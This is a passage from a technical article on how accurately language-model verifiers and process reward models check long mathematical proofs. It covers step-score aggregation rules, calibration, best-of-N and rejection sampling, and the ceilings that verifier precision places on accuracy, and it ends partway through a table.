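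Wang and colleagues varied depth in a synthetic task, summing triangles of numbers. They inserted an error into half of the worked solutions. With Llama-3.3-70B, their method's score fell from 98% at depth 2 to 57% at depth 8, while a method that checks each block only against what precedes it fell from 99% to 47%. The decline is much steeper than in Guo and colleagues' results, although arithmetic on a triangle may not closely resemble a proof.

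ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) and Hard2Verify (Pandit et al.) report where errors occur, but not how verifiers' accuracy varies with an error's position. Most errors in ProcessBench are early, while those in Hard2Verify tend to appear after the first few steps. Neither benchmark can therefore show whether a verifier is as reliable at step 80 as at step 8.

### Rewriting a proof into separate modules

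One response to long proofs is to change what the verifier reads. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow the structure of formal proofs while keeping the wording in ordinary language:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. Each states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, as well as which other modules it uses. The model can then compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair any differences.
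2. The model checks each module separately. It takes the conclusions of the modules it relies on as given, but checks that their premises hold.
3. A further call to the model collects the reported errors, applies a chosen level of strictness, and matches the surviving objections to steps of the original proof.
4. The system repeats the whole process several times and rejects the proof if any run does.

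In one olympiad proof, an early proposition shows that a set cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma wrongly uses it to conclude that all non-zero members of the set have the same sign. The rewritten proof puts the proposition's exact statement next to the lemma's argument, which makes the mismatch easy to see.

On Hard2Verify, the amount of text in each check did not grow with the length of the proof, which should help keep *f* from rising towards the end of the proof. The number of modules still grows with the proof, so the δ/*n* rule applies to each check.

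Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on all 200 Hard2Verify proofs with GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs, both their method and an ordinary prompt had flagged about 90% of wrong steps. The share of flawed proofs in which the verifier flagged every wrong step was about the same or slightly higher with their method.

The clearer gain was in *false errors per proof*, the average number of correct steps that a verifier flags. This is close to *nf*, which determines how many correct proofs the verifier accepts. The new method reduced it by 28%, so a proof could be 39% longer with the same expected number of false alarms. That is useful, but small compared with the tenfold reduction in *f* needed for proofs ten times as long.

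The modules themselves seem to matter, because grading each original step separately did worse than the full method, whether the model saw the whole solution or only the step it was grading.

Research mathematics is harder to check. In 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs. On 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, a single run of the new method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors that referees had reported, compared with 54% for the ordinary prompt, a difference of about three errors. Precision was nearly equal.

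### Requiring the verifier to justify every step

Sun's strict step-level verification puts the burden of proof on the solution. Instead of looking for mistakes, the verifier tries to write a more detailed derivation of each step:

1. It divides the proof into steps and marks them all "open".
2. For the most critical open step, it writes out the derivation and lists the facts taken from the proof, the results taken from the literature, and the trivial background separately.
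3. It marks the step "verified" only if the derivation is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source and applies in this context.
4. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can show a specific fault. It then re-examines the objection, and reopens the step if the problem is merely one of wording or convention.
5. It accepts the proof when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if a flaw survives re-examination, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

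An undecided step therefore counts against the proof, which lowers *m* and raises *f*. The results on the 21 research-level proofs are consistent with this design: there were no false acceptances and three false rejections.

When the same model checked the proofs sentence by sentence without these rules, it also judged 18 of the 21 correctly, with one false acceptance and two false rejections. Using the rules led to one fewer false acceptance and one more false rejection, a difference that could be chance on so few proofs. Sun's verifier rejected all ten invalid proofs, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

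Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had seen public material about these proofs in training, which would make its result a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

### Adjusting strictness from inside the model

A prompted verifier usually writes one paragraph about each step. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that its leaning towards acceptance or rejection is already present in its internal activations at the paragraph break before it discusses the step. They changed that leaning without retraining the model:

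1. They had the verifier judge each of a set of flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions in which it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything.
2. They averaged the activations that preceded correct rejections and subtracted the average for false acceptances. The difference is a "strict" direction. Correct solutions gave a "lenient" direction in the same way.
3. When the verifier judged a new solution, they added a multiple of one direction to its activations at each paragraph break.

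On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the strict direction reduced under-critical mistakes, where the verifier accepts a flawed solution, by up to 33%. The lenient direction reduced over-critical mistakes, where it rejects a correct one, by up to 57%. Each direction tended to increase the other kind of mistake.

To reduce this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues added a small classifier that guesses whether a solution is correct and chooses the direction accordingly. The system also leaves activations unchanged where they already point the right way. On ProcessBench, this raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same gain as a majority vote over four runs, with a quarter of the compute. On Hard2Verify, the verifier FARE-20B also improved, though it remained far behind GPT-5. It accepted 81% of correct proofs, up from 76%, and located the error in 37% of flawed ones, up from 29%.

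How strict a verifier should be depends on the number of steps, *n*, so benchmarks of short solutions can't show which setting is best for long proofs. Suppose a strict setting wrongly flags 2% of correct steps (*f*) and misses 10% of errors (*m*), while a lenient one has *f* = 0.5% and *m* = 25%. On seven-step solutions with the error at step 4, the strict setting has the higher F1, 86 against 84. At 100 steps, the strict setting accepts only 13% of correct proofs, while the lenient one accepts 61%. Tuning a verifier on ProcessBench may therefore make it too strict for long proofs.

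### What human labels cannot settle

All these rates are calculated as if the annotators were right, but annotators often disagree. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48%. Barkallah and colleagues likewise kept only the research proofs on which the referees' overall verdicts agreed. Both sets therefore leave out many borderline cases, and verifiers probably make more errors on ordinary proofs than these benchmarks suggest.

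Much of the disagreement concerns gaps. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, and rely on the annotator's expertise to decide. Hard2Verify allows a proof to say that a second case follows "by a similar argument" if the argument does carry over. If a verifier rejects the step because the second case isn't written out, this is counted as a false rejection, although a stricter examiner might agree with the verifier. According to the instructions, a proof that omits a case also has no concrete step to mark for the omission.

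One of the valid proofs that Sun's verifier rejected inverts the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem specifies only that the matrix is positive semidefinite, so some of those entries could be zero. Specialists accept the step because they assume that matrices of this kind have a positive diagonal, but the verifier's objection is correct under the stated definition.

Label errors also limit how low an *f* anyone can measure. If a verifier flags an error that the annotators missed, the flag is counted as a false rejection. Huang and colleagues reviewed some of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections and judged that half had caught critical errors the graders missed. Accepting 95% of correct 100-step proofs requires an *f* of at most about 0.05%, and to confirm a rate that low, the annotators would have to wrongly pass well under one step in 2,000.

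## Turning step scores into a ranking of solutions

A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a graded score, so it can choose between two solutions even when a verifier that only passes or flags steps would pass both. In the usual procedure, *best-of-N*, a generator writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This requires a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one number.

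Suppose a verifier scores each step of three solutions to the same problem. Solution A has 10 steps, each scored 0.98. Solution B has 40 steps, each scored 0.99. Solution C also has 40 steps, with 39 scored 0.995 and one, somewhere in the middle, scored 0.40.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 | A, B, C |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.40 | B, A, C |
| Mean | 0.9800 | 0.9900 | 0.9801 | B, C, A |
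| Geometric mean | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.973 | B, A, C |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 | C, B, A |

(The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product.) Each of the three solutions comes first under at least one rule.

### What each rule assumes

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and the steps are independent, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The product penalises length because a longer solution has more steps that could be wrong.

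The product of the step scores equals the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct *given* that all earlier steps are. The steps don't have to be independent. Labels that stop at the first mistake encourage scores of this kind, because the PRM is then trained on a step only when every earlier step is correct.

The minimum is the score of a solution's weakest step. It equals the probability that the whole solution is correct only in the extreme case where the weakest step is wrong whenever any step is. In general, the true probability lies between 1 minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities and the minimum. With calibrated scores, A is therefore correct with probability between 0.80 and 0.98, B between 0.60 and 0.99, and C between 0.21 and 0.40. C is the worst of the three however the errors are related, so ranking by the mean wrongly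 places it above A. The order of A and B depends on how much the errors in B's 40 steps overlap.

The mean lets good steps make up for a bad one, even though one wrong step invalidates a proof. The geometric mean has a milder version of the same problem. If C had 399 steps scored 0.995 instead of 39, its geometric mean would be 0.993, higher than B's, despite the step scored 0.40.

The minimum also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. If we join B's steps into ten groups of four, a calibrated PRM should score each group 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. The product is still 0.67, but the minimum falls from 0.99 to 0.961, which puts B behind A. A solution can therefore rise or fall in the ranking by minimum just because it was written with more or fewer line breaks.

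The minimum step score also penalizes longer solutions. If a PRM mistakenly scores one correct step in 100 below 0.5, 63% of correct 100-step solutions have a minimum below 0.5. The same compounding makes a strict verifier reject long proofs.

### Small errors multiplied by *n*

The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the scores. If every score is too high by a small amount ε, and the scores are close to 1, each logarithm is too high by about ε and the sum by about *n*ε:

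$$\log\prod_{t=1}^{n}(q_t+\varepsilon)\;\approx\;\log\prod_{t=1}^{n}q_t+n\varepsilon ,$$

where $q_t$ is the true probability that step *t* is correct. Suppose B's scores should be 0.99 but the PRM gives 0.995. The logarithm of the product rises by 0.2 and the product from 0.67 to 0.82, just above A's. At 1,000 steps, the same half-point error would multiply the product by about 150.

To keep the product within 5% of its true value, the average error per step must be at most about 0.05/*n*, or 0.05% at 100 steps. This is the δ/*n* rule applied to calibration. Errors in random directions do less harm because they partly cancel. Over 100 steps, independent errors of half a percentage point in either direction typically shift the product's logarithm by 0.05, compared with 0.5 if they all go the same way.

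Few PRMs come close to this standard. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports the *expected calibration error* of a model that judges whether each step is correct. To calculate this error, steps with similar scores are grouped, and the gaps between the scores and the actual share of correct steps in each group are averaged. Adjusting the scores with 100 labelled examples cut the error from 0.073 to 0.011. An error of 0.011 in the same direction at every step would still change the product for a 100-step solution by a factor of three.

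A low calibration error isn't enough either. If 95% of steps are correct, a PRM that scores every step 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Multiplying the scores would select the solution with the fewest steps.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-N doesn't need calibrated solution scores, because only their order affects the choice. Adjusting the *step* scores without changing their order, however, can change the rankings of solutions by product and by mean, though not by minimum or by last step. For example, raising 0.99 to 0.995 and leaving 0.98 alone preserves the order of the steps but puts B ahead of A by product. The minimum is therefore safer when a PRM orders steps well but its probabilities are unreliable.

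Park and colleagues also sampled continuations from many partial solutions and compared the success rates with two PRMs' scores. The scores tended to be too high, especially for weaker generators and harder competition problems. Some of this gap may come from comparing a step's correctness with its value, which are different things.

### The first large test, with human labels

Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on their 800,000 human step labels and scored each solution by the product of its step scores. They compared it with an outcome verifier and with majority voting, which uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer. With 1,860 solutions for each of 500 problems from the MATH competition set, the PRM picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. Scoring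 by the minimum step score worked nearly as well as using the product.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The outcome verifier's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's contained a high proportion of convincing wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford to have people label everything again, so they used their large PRM as a substitute for human labellers and trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

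- whether each step was correct, up to the first mistake, according to the large PRM
- whether the whole solution was correct, according to the large PRM
- whether the final answer matched the answer key.

Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also did better than final-answer labels, which don't penalise bad reasoning.

Their explanation is that labeling a whole solution "wrong" provides little information when most solutions to a hard problem contain an error. The verifier has to infer which step was wrong, whereas a step label gives the location. This advantage should grow with *n*, although the experiments didn't test long proofs.

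The PRM also did best on recent exams that couldn't have been in the models' training data. On 234 questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting.

### Labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM without human labels. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and labelled a step correct if any of eight sampled continuations reached that answer, a rule that Zhang and colleagues later adopted. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. The trained PRM scored each solution by its lowest step score. The table shows results for one generator, Llama 2 70B, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and on the same 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used,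 with 256 solutions per problem.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.0% | 39.4% |
| Outcome verifier | 91.8% | 40.4% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 93.2% | 44.5% |
| Vote weighted by PRM score | 92.4% | 45.2% |

The PRM's lead over the outcome verifier was larger on MATH, whose problems take more steps. There, a PRM trained on the automatic labels even did better than one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest this was because the automatic set was four times larger and its solutions were more like those the PRM later had to judge than the human-labelled solutions, which GPT-4 had written.

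People also labeled 160 steps from grade-school math solutions. With four continuations per step, the automatic labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Using more continuations lowered the agreement, because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

One of their examples illustrates the problem. An exam question describes an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. In its second step, the solution that the PRM chose gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the common difference. The correct sum is 108 + 15*d*. The solution still reaches the right values, *d* = −3 and a 13th term of −18, presumably because a matching error in the sum of seven terms cancelled the first. The PRM gave the incorrect step a score of 0.85. That score is reasonable as an estimate of whether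 the solution will reach the right answer, but too high as a judgement of the step. The outcome verifier did worse, because it chose a solution with the wrong answer.

### Choosing well without finding errors

A score trained on continuations estimates a value function, and values shouldn't be multiplied. For example, a generator might have a 10% chance of solving a hard problem at first, and a 90% chance once it finds the key idea. If it finds the idea at step 5, a perfect value function gives each of the first four steps a score of about 0.1, although all four are correct. The product of the solution's step scores is then below 0.0001, and their minimum is about 0.1. It's more sensible to use the last score, because it already takes the whole solution into account.

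Zhang and colleagues made this argument and tested it on several PRMs. For PRMs trained on continuations, choosing solutions by the last score worked much better than choosing by the product or the minimum. For PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model judge, the product and the minimum worked better.

They also compared how well PRMs choose solutions with how well PRMs find errors. The first score in the table is the average accuracy on seven problem sets when the PRM chooses, from eight solutions, the one with the highest product of step scores. The second score measures how well the PRM locates the first wrong step on ProcessBench.

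| Source of training labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three PRMs rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The best-of-8 accuracies are within two percentage points of one another, and all are below the 66.2% that majority voting achieved without a PRM. One PRM can therefore be much better than another at finding errors without choosing better answers.

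One reason is that best-of-N experiments count only final answers. A PRM should give a low score to a right answer with bad reasoning, but the test may penalise it for doing so. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind. The PRM trained with Math-Shepherd's method and released with it located the error in 14% of them on average, and the one trained on human labels in 38%. Their own final models, trained only on solutions where the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was, reached 54% and 58%.

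Another reason is that some PRMs mostly evaluate the answer. For four of the PRMs they examined, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In an eight-step solution, chance would put it there about 12% of the time. The final step usually states the answer, so a product or minimum of these scores behaves much like an outcome verifier's score. Such a PRM would probably be less useful on a proof, where the last line only restates the claim to be proved.

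Best-of-N accuracy is weak evidence that a verifier can check a proof. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM chose a right answer 69.3% of the time and scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. An outcome verifier of the same size chose a right answer 68.9% of the time, but scored 38.9 on ProcessBench when they applied it step by step.

### Short solutions and long steps

Multiplying scores rewards leaving out steps. Removing any step with a score below 1 raises the product of the remaining scores, whether or not the argument needed that step. If C's author deletes the step scored 0.40, C's product rises from 0.33 to 0.82 and C moves from last place to first. If the other steps depended on that step, C now has a gap. A good PRM would give the next step a lower score, but only if it detects the gap.

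*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how often such deletions change the choice. Zheng took groups of 32 solutions, deleted one step from one solution in each group, and replaced another candidate with the shortened version. Seven verifiers then scored the edited groups from two problem sets. In all 14 combinations of verifier and problem set, the edit changed the choice more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For a recent PRM from Qwen, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance.

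Deleting a step can also raise the geometric mean, but only if the step scored below that mean. The minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single worst one. These rules therefore reward removing a doubtful step but not a routine one.

The length of each step also affects the ranking. *CoLD* (2025) added words to steps without changing their content and found that PRMs consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Multiplying step scores therefore favors solutions with a few wordy steps, because each step scores higher and there are fewer scores to multiply.

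A general language model may have the opposite bias. *LUCID* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of reasoning steps with the share that were actually correct. The ratings were too low by 7 to 10 percentage points on steps of up to 200 characters and by about 30 points on longer steps. Part of the gap on longer steps comes from their position, because they tend to occur late in a solution and GPT-5-mini also underrated late steps. The model underrated restatements in the last fifth of a solution the most, by 44 points, possibly because it penalised repetition or dependence on earlier steps. If other verifiers also underrate later steps more than earlier ones, *f* rises with the position of the step.

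PRMs also tend to score plausible mistakes too highly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces this partly to the training data. Even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error, so the data contains far more correct steps than wrong ones, and the PRM becomes biased towards high scores.

Scoring wrong steps too high makes the length penalty more harmful. A wrong step scored 0.9 lowers the product about as much as ten correct steps scored 0.99 each. A 10-step solution with one such mistake and nine steps scored 0.99 gets 0.822, while a correct 20-step solution with every step scored 0.99 gets 0.818, so best-of-N would return the flawed one.

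### Which rule works best

The training labels are the best guide. The last score suits PRMs trained on continuations, and the product or the minimum suits those trained to judge whether steps are correct. Beyond that, recent comparisons show only small differences:

- Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without any step labels. With three small generators, the last score beat the product by 1.0 point, 0.1 points and nothing.
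- In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, and the *maximum* did badly. The paper uses the minimum anyway, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof.
- In *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers problems with images, the geometric mean was best or nearly best at choosing among eight solutions.
- With the Qwen PRM, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean each led to 447 right answers out of 500 on grade-school problems, and to 372 and 369 on MATH.

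The two rules disagree more often than the last result shows. On the MATH problems, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions 216 times out of 500, but in 149 of those cases both solutions had the right answer. Someone who wants only the answer can use either rule, but the two may give different arguments, and these experiments don't show which rule is better for finding a sound one.

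The differences are also small because the solutions are short. If every candidate has the same number of steps, the product and the geometric mean always rank them in the same order, and candidates with six and nine steps are close to this case. The rules should disagree much more when comparing a 50-step proof with a 500-step one, but I know of no comparison of the rules at such lengths. For a PRM trained on step correctness, the product is the better rule in principle, but only if the calibration error is small compared with 1/*n*. Otherwise the minimum seems safer.

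When problems have final answers, a system can do better by pooling the solutions than by picking one. *SCAN* (2025) found that adding up the minimum scores behind each answer worked better than returning the solution with the highest minimum. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the best way to weight such votes, assuming that solutions and their scores are independent once the true answer is fixed. A solution with score *s* should get the weight

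$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{right answer})}{P(s\mid\text{wrong answer})}+\log\frac{q(K-1)}{1-q},$$

where *q* is the generator's accuracy on the problem and *K* is the number of different answers. The first term measures how strongly the score suggests a right answer. The second measures how much more often the generator gives the right answer than any particular wrong one.

These weights can be negative, so a low score can count against an answer. Suppose three solutions to the cosine problem give the wrong answer, 28, and score 0.4 each, while one gives 152 and scores 0.9. A majority vote chooses 28, and so does a vote weighted by the raw scores, by 1.2 to 0.9. Kuang and colleagues' simplest good approximation gives each solution the weight log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) − log(*b*/(1 − *b*)). They choose the threshold *b* using problems with known answers. With *b* = 0.5, the vote chooses 152, by 2.2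 to −1.2.

They tested this approximation on MATH with five generators and 32 solutions per problem. With the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' final PRMs, calibrated voting was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.8% for best-of-N and 57.1% for majority voting. With a weaker PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels, best-of-N was right 52.7% of the time, less than majority voting, while calibrated voting reached 57.6%. Voting thus protects against a poor PRM, and calibration lets a good one contribute more. The best threshold differed between generators, so it has to be set separately for each.

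This kind of voting can't help with proofs. Every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the same statement, so voting on final answers can't distinguish between attempts, and a high score for one attempt is no reason to trust the reasoning in another.

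## How accurate a verifier must be to pick a correct solution

A system that samples many proofs of a theorem and returns one of them can fail because no sample is correct, or because the verifier picks a wrong proof when a correct one was available. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one sample is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, coverage with *N* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For *p* = 5%, coverage is 40% with 10 samples and 99.4% with 100. But the 100 samples also include about 95 wrong proofs, any of which the verifier might pick.

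Coverage grows more slowly in practice, because a generator tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B's attempts at 128 MATH problems succeed 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples per problem would cover 96% of them. Ten samples cover only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. With thousands of samples, coverage still reaches 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stays near 43%.

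The choice of verifier determines how much of this gap a system can close. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a test with 32 samples for each of 512 grade-school problems. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect verifier would have picked a right answer for 77.2% of the problems. Majority voting picked one for 45.5%, and a verifier that checked only the answer's format picked one for 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

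### From acceptance rates to precision

Suppose the verifier accepts a correct solution with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *w*. These rates describe whole solutions, unlike *f* and *m*. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)w}.$$

With *p* = 5%, *a* = 80% and *w* = 5%, a thousand samples contain 50 correct solutions and 950 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 40 of the correct solutions and about 48 of the wrong ones, so only 46% of the solutions it accepts are correct, even though it judges 94% of all the samples correctly.

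The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{w}.$$

A sample starts with odds of 1 to 19 of being correct, and acceptance multiplies these odds by *a*/*w*, which is 16 here. For 95% precision the odds must reach 19 to 1, so *a*/*w* must be 361. If *a* stays at 80%, *w* has to fall to 0.22%. Raising *a* to 100% instead would barely help, because *a*/*w* would rise only to 20.

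To pick a correct solution, a verifier must be more accurate when solutions are longer, mainly because longer solutions are less often correct. The table shows how accurate it must be to reach 95% precision if the generator makes a mistake on 1% of steps.

| Steps | Samples that are correct | Required *a*/*w* | Highest *w* if *a* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2 | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 33 | 2.4% |
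| 300 | 5% | 370 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 440,000 | 0.0002% |

The problem in the last row is less severe than it appears, because *w* should also fall with length if longer proofs have more flaws and the verifier misses each flaw independently of the others.

Measured values of *a*/*w* are mostly low. On the olympiad proofs of Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted 86% of correct proofs and 6% of flawed ones, a ratio of about 14. At that ratio, GPT-5 reaches 95% precision only if the generator is right at least 57% of the time. o4-mini accepted 98% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones, so the generator would have to be right at least 85% of the time for the same precision.

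GPT-5 judged proofs less accurately on harder problems. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had it judge 48 proofs of the two hardest problems they took from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong, but it accepted seven, a *w* of about 15%. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. At that *w*, precision would be only 27% for a generator that is right 5% of the time, even if GPT-5 accepted every correct proof.

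When correct proofs are rare, a stricter prompt can greatly increase the share of accepted proofs that are correct. Mahdavi and colleagues tried several prompts with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on competition proofs. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt from Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

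### Sampling until something passes

A common procedure is to keep sampling until the verifier accepts something. Let *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*w* be the chance that it accepts a given sample. Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a correct solution within *N* samples is

$$\frac{pa}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The fraction in front is the precision, and the bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution. Sampling more solutions increases only the bracket.

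| Samples | Coverage | Returns a correct solution | Returns a wrong solution | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 46% | 54% | 0.01% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; presented at ICLR 2026) draws the general conclusion that resampling can't reduce the chance that an accepted solution is wrong, so it can't raise accuracy above the verifier's precision, however much computing power is available. False rejections mostly increase the number of samples needed. A proof checker for a formal language avoids this ceiling because its *w* is essentially zero, meaning it almost never accepts a wrong proof.

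With only a few samples, though, false rejections matter. Iyengar examined a system that writes software patches and uses a language model as the verifier. A single patch fixed the issue 32.5% of the time. Discarding patches that the verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the system had no second attempt to replace the correct patches it discarded.

### Later passes are less trustworthy

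The ceiling differs between problems, and sampling until a solution passes uses most of the attempts on problems where the ceiling is lowest. Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard tasks, using numbers that fit Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The language model solves them with probability 87% and hard ones with probability 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

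A program is correct 84% of the time if the verifier accepts the first attempt, 58% if it rejects the first and accepts the second, and 42% if it rejects two and accepts the third. The rate falls because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on a hard task only 37% of accepted programs are correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting a third attempt is more likely to do harm than good, so the system should give up after two.

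*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that had passed a verifier and found that the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Language models doing the same check underestimated the verifier's errors.

A proof accepted after 500 failed attempts at a theorem therefore deserves much less trust than one accepted on the first attempt, even if the verifier's report is equally favourable. If a system reports only the accepted proof, the reader cannot tell how many attempts failed before it.

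### Weak and strong generators

Stroebl and colleagues tested the ceiling on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each task has a few unit tests from the original benchmark and a much larger hidden set. They used the original tests as the verifier and the larger set to determine which programs were correct. Most models generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

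Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could bring them up to that accuracy. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models examined. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

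This can be consistent with Iyengar's finding that, across 17 models on HumanEval+, the share of wrong programs that passed the tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model also writes fewer wrong programs, so its passing programs can still be more likely to be correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its passing programs are correct.

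Zhou and colleagues found the same rise in *w* for mathematical solutions. Iyengar found that adjusting the threshold for each generator partly corrects this in verifiers that output scores. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so, as one would expect by chance.

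### What the ROC curve determines

If a verifier outputs scores, its *a* and *w* depend on the threshold for acceptance, and lowering the threshold raises both. The *ROC curve* plots *a* against *w* as the threshold moves from the strictest setting, at the bottom left, to the most lenient, at the top right. The curve is a diagonal line for a verifier that guesses and starts at *a* = 100% for a perfect one.

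Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given problem, this curve and *p* determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling (drawing until a score reaches the threshold) and best-of-*N*. For rejection sampling, the accuracy is the precision at the chosen point on the curve. For best-of-*N*, it is

$$1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(w)^{N-1}\,dw,$$

where

$$\psi(w)=(1-p)(1-w)+p\,(1-a(w)).$$

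Here ψ(*w*) is the probability that a random sample scores below the threshold that a fraction *w* of wrong solutions pass. The integral adds up the ways a wrong solution can outscore the other *N* − 1 samples.

Their main theorem concerns large *N*. If some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, the accuracy of best-of-*N* approaches 100%. Otherwise, provided the curve is smooth near the bottom left, it approaches

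$$\frac{\sigma p}{\sigma p+(1-p)},$$

where σ is the slope of the ROC curve at that corner. This is Bayes' rule again with σ in place of *a*/*w*. The slope measures how much more likely a correct solution is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top of the range. With *p* = 5%, a slope of 16 limits accuracy to 46%, and a limit of 95% requires a slope of 361. Rejection sampling has the same limit, although it reaches a given accuracy with fewer samples on average if the curve bends downwards throughout.

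### Two verifiers that look the same with two samples

With *N* = 2, the accuracy of best-of-*N* depends only on *p* and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), but with large *N* it depends on the curve's shape near its bottom-left corner. Two verifiers with the same AUC can therefore perform equally well at *N* = 2 but very differently at large *N*.

Imagine a verifier that gives its highest scores to 60% of correct solutions and never to a wrong one, but can't tell the remaining solutions apart. Imagine another that gives its lowest scores to 60% of wrong solutions and never to a correct one, but again can't tell the rest apart. Both have an AUC of 0.8. With a generator that is right 5% of the time, best-of-*N* returns a correct solution this often:

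| Samples | Verifier that recognises 60% of correct solutions | Verifier that recognises 60% of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
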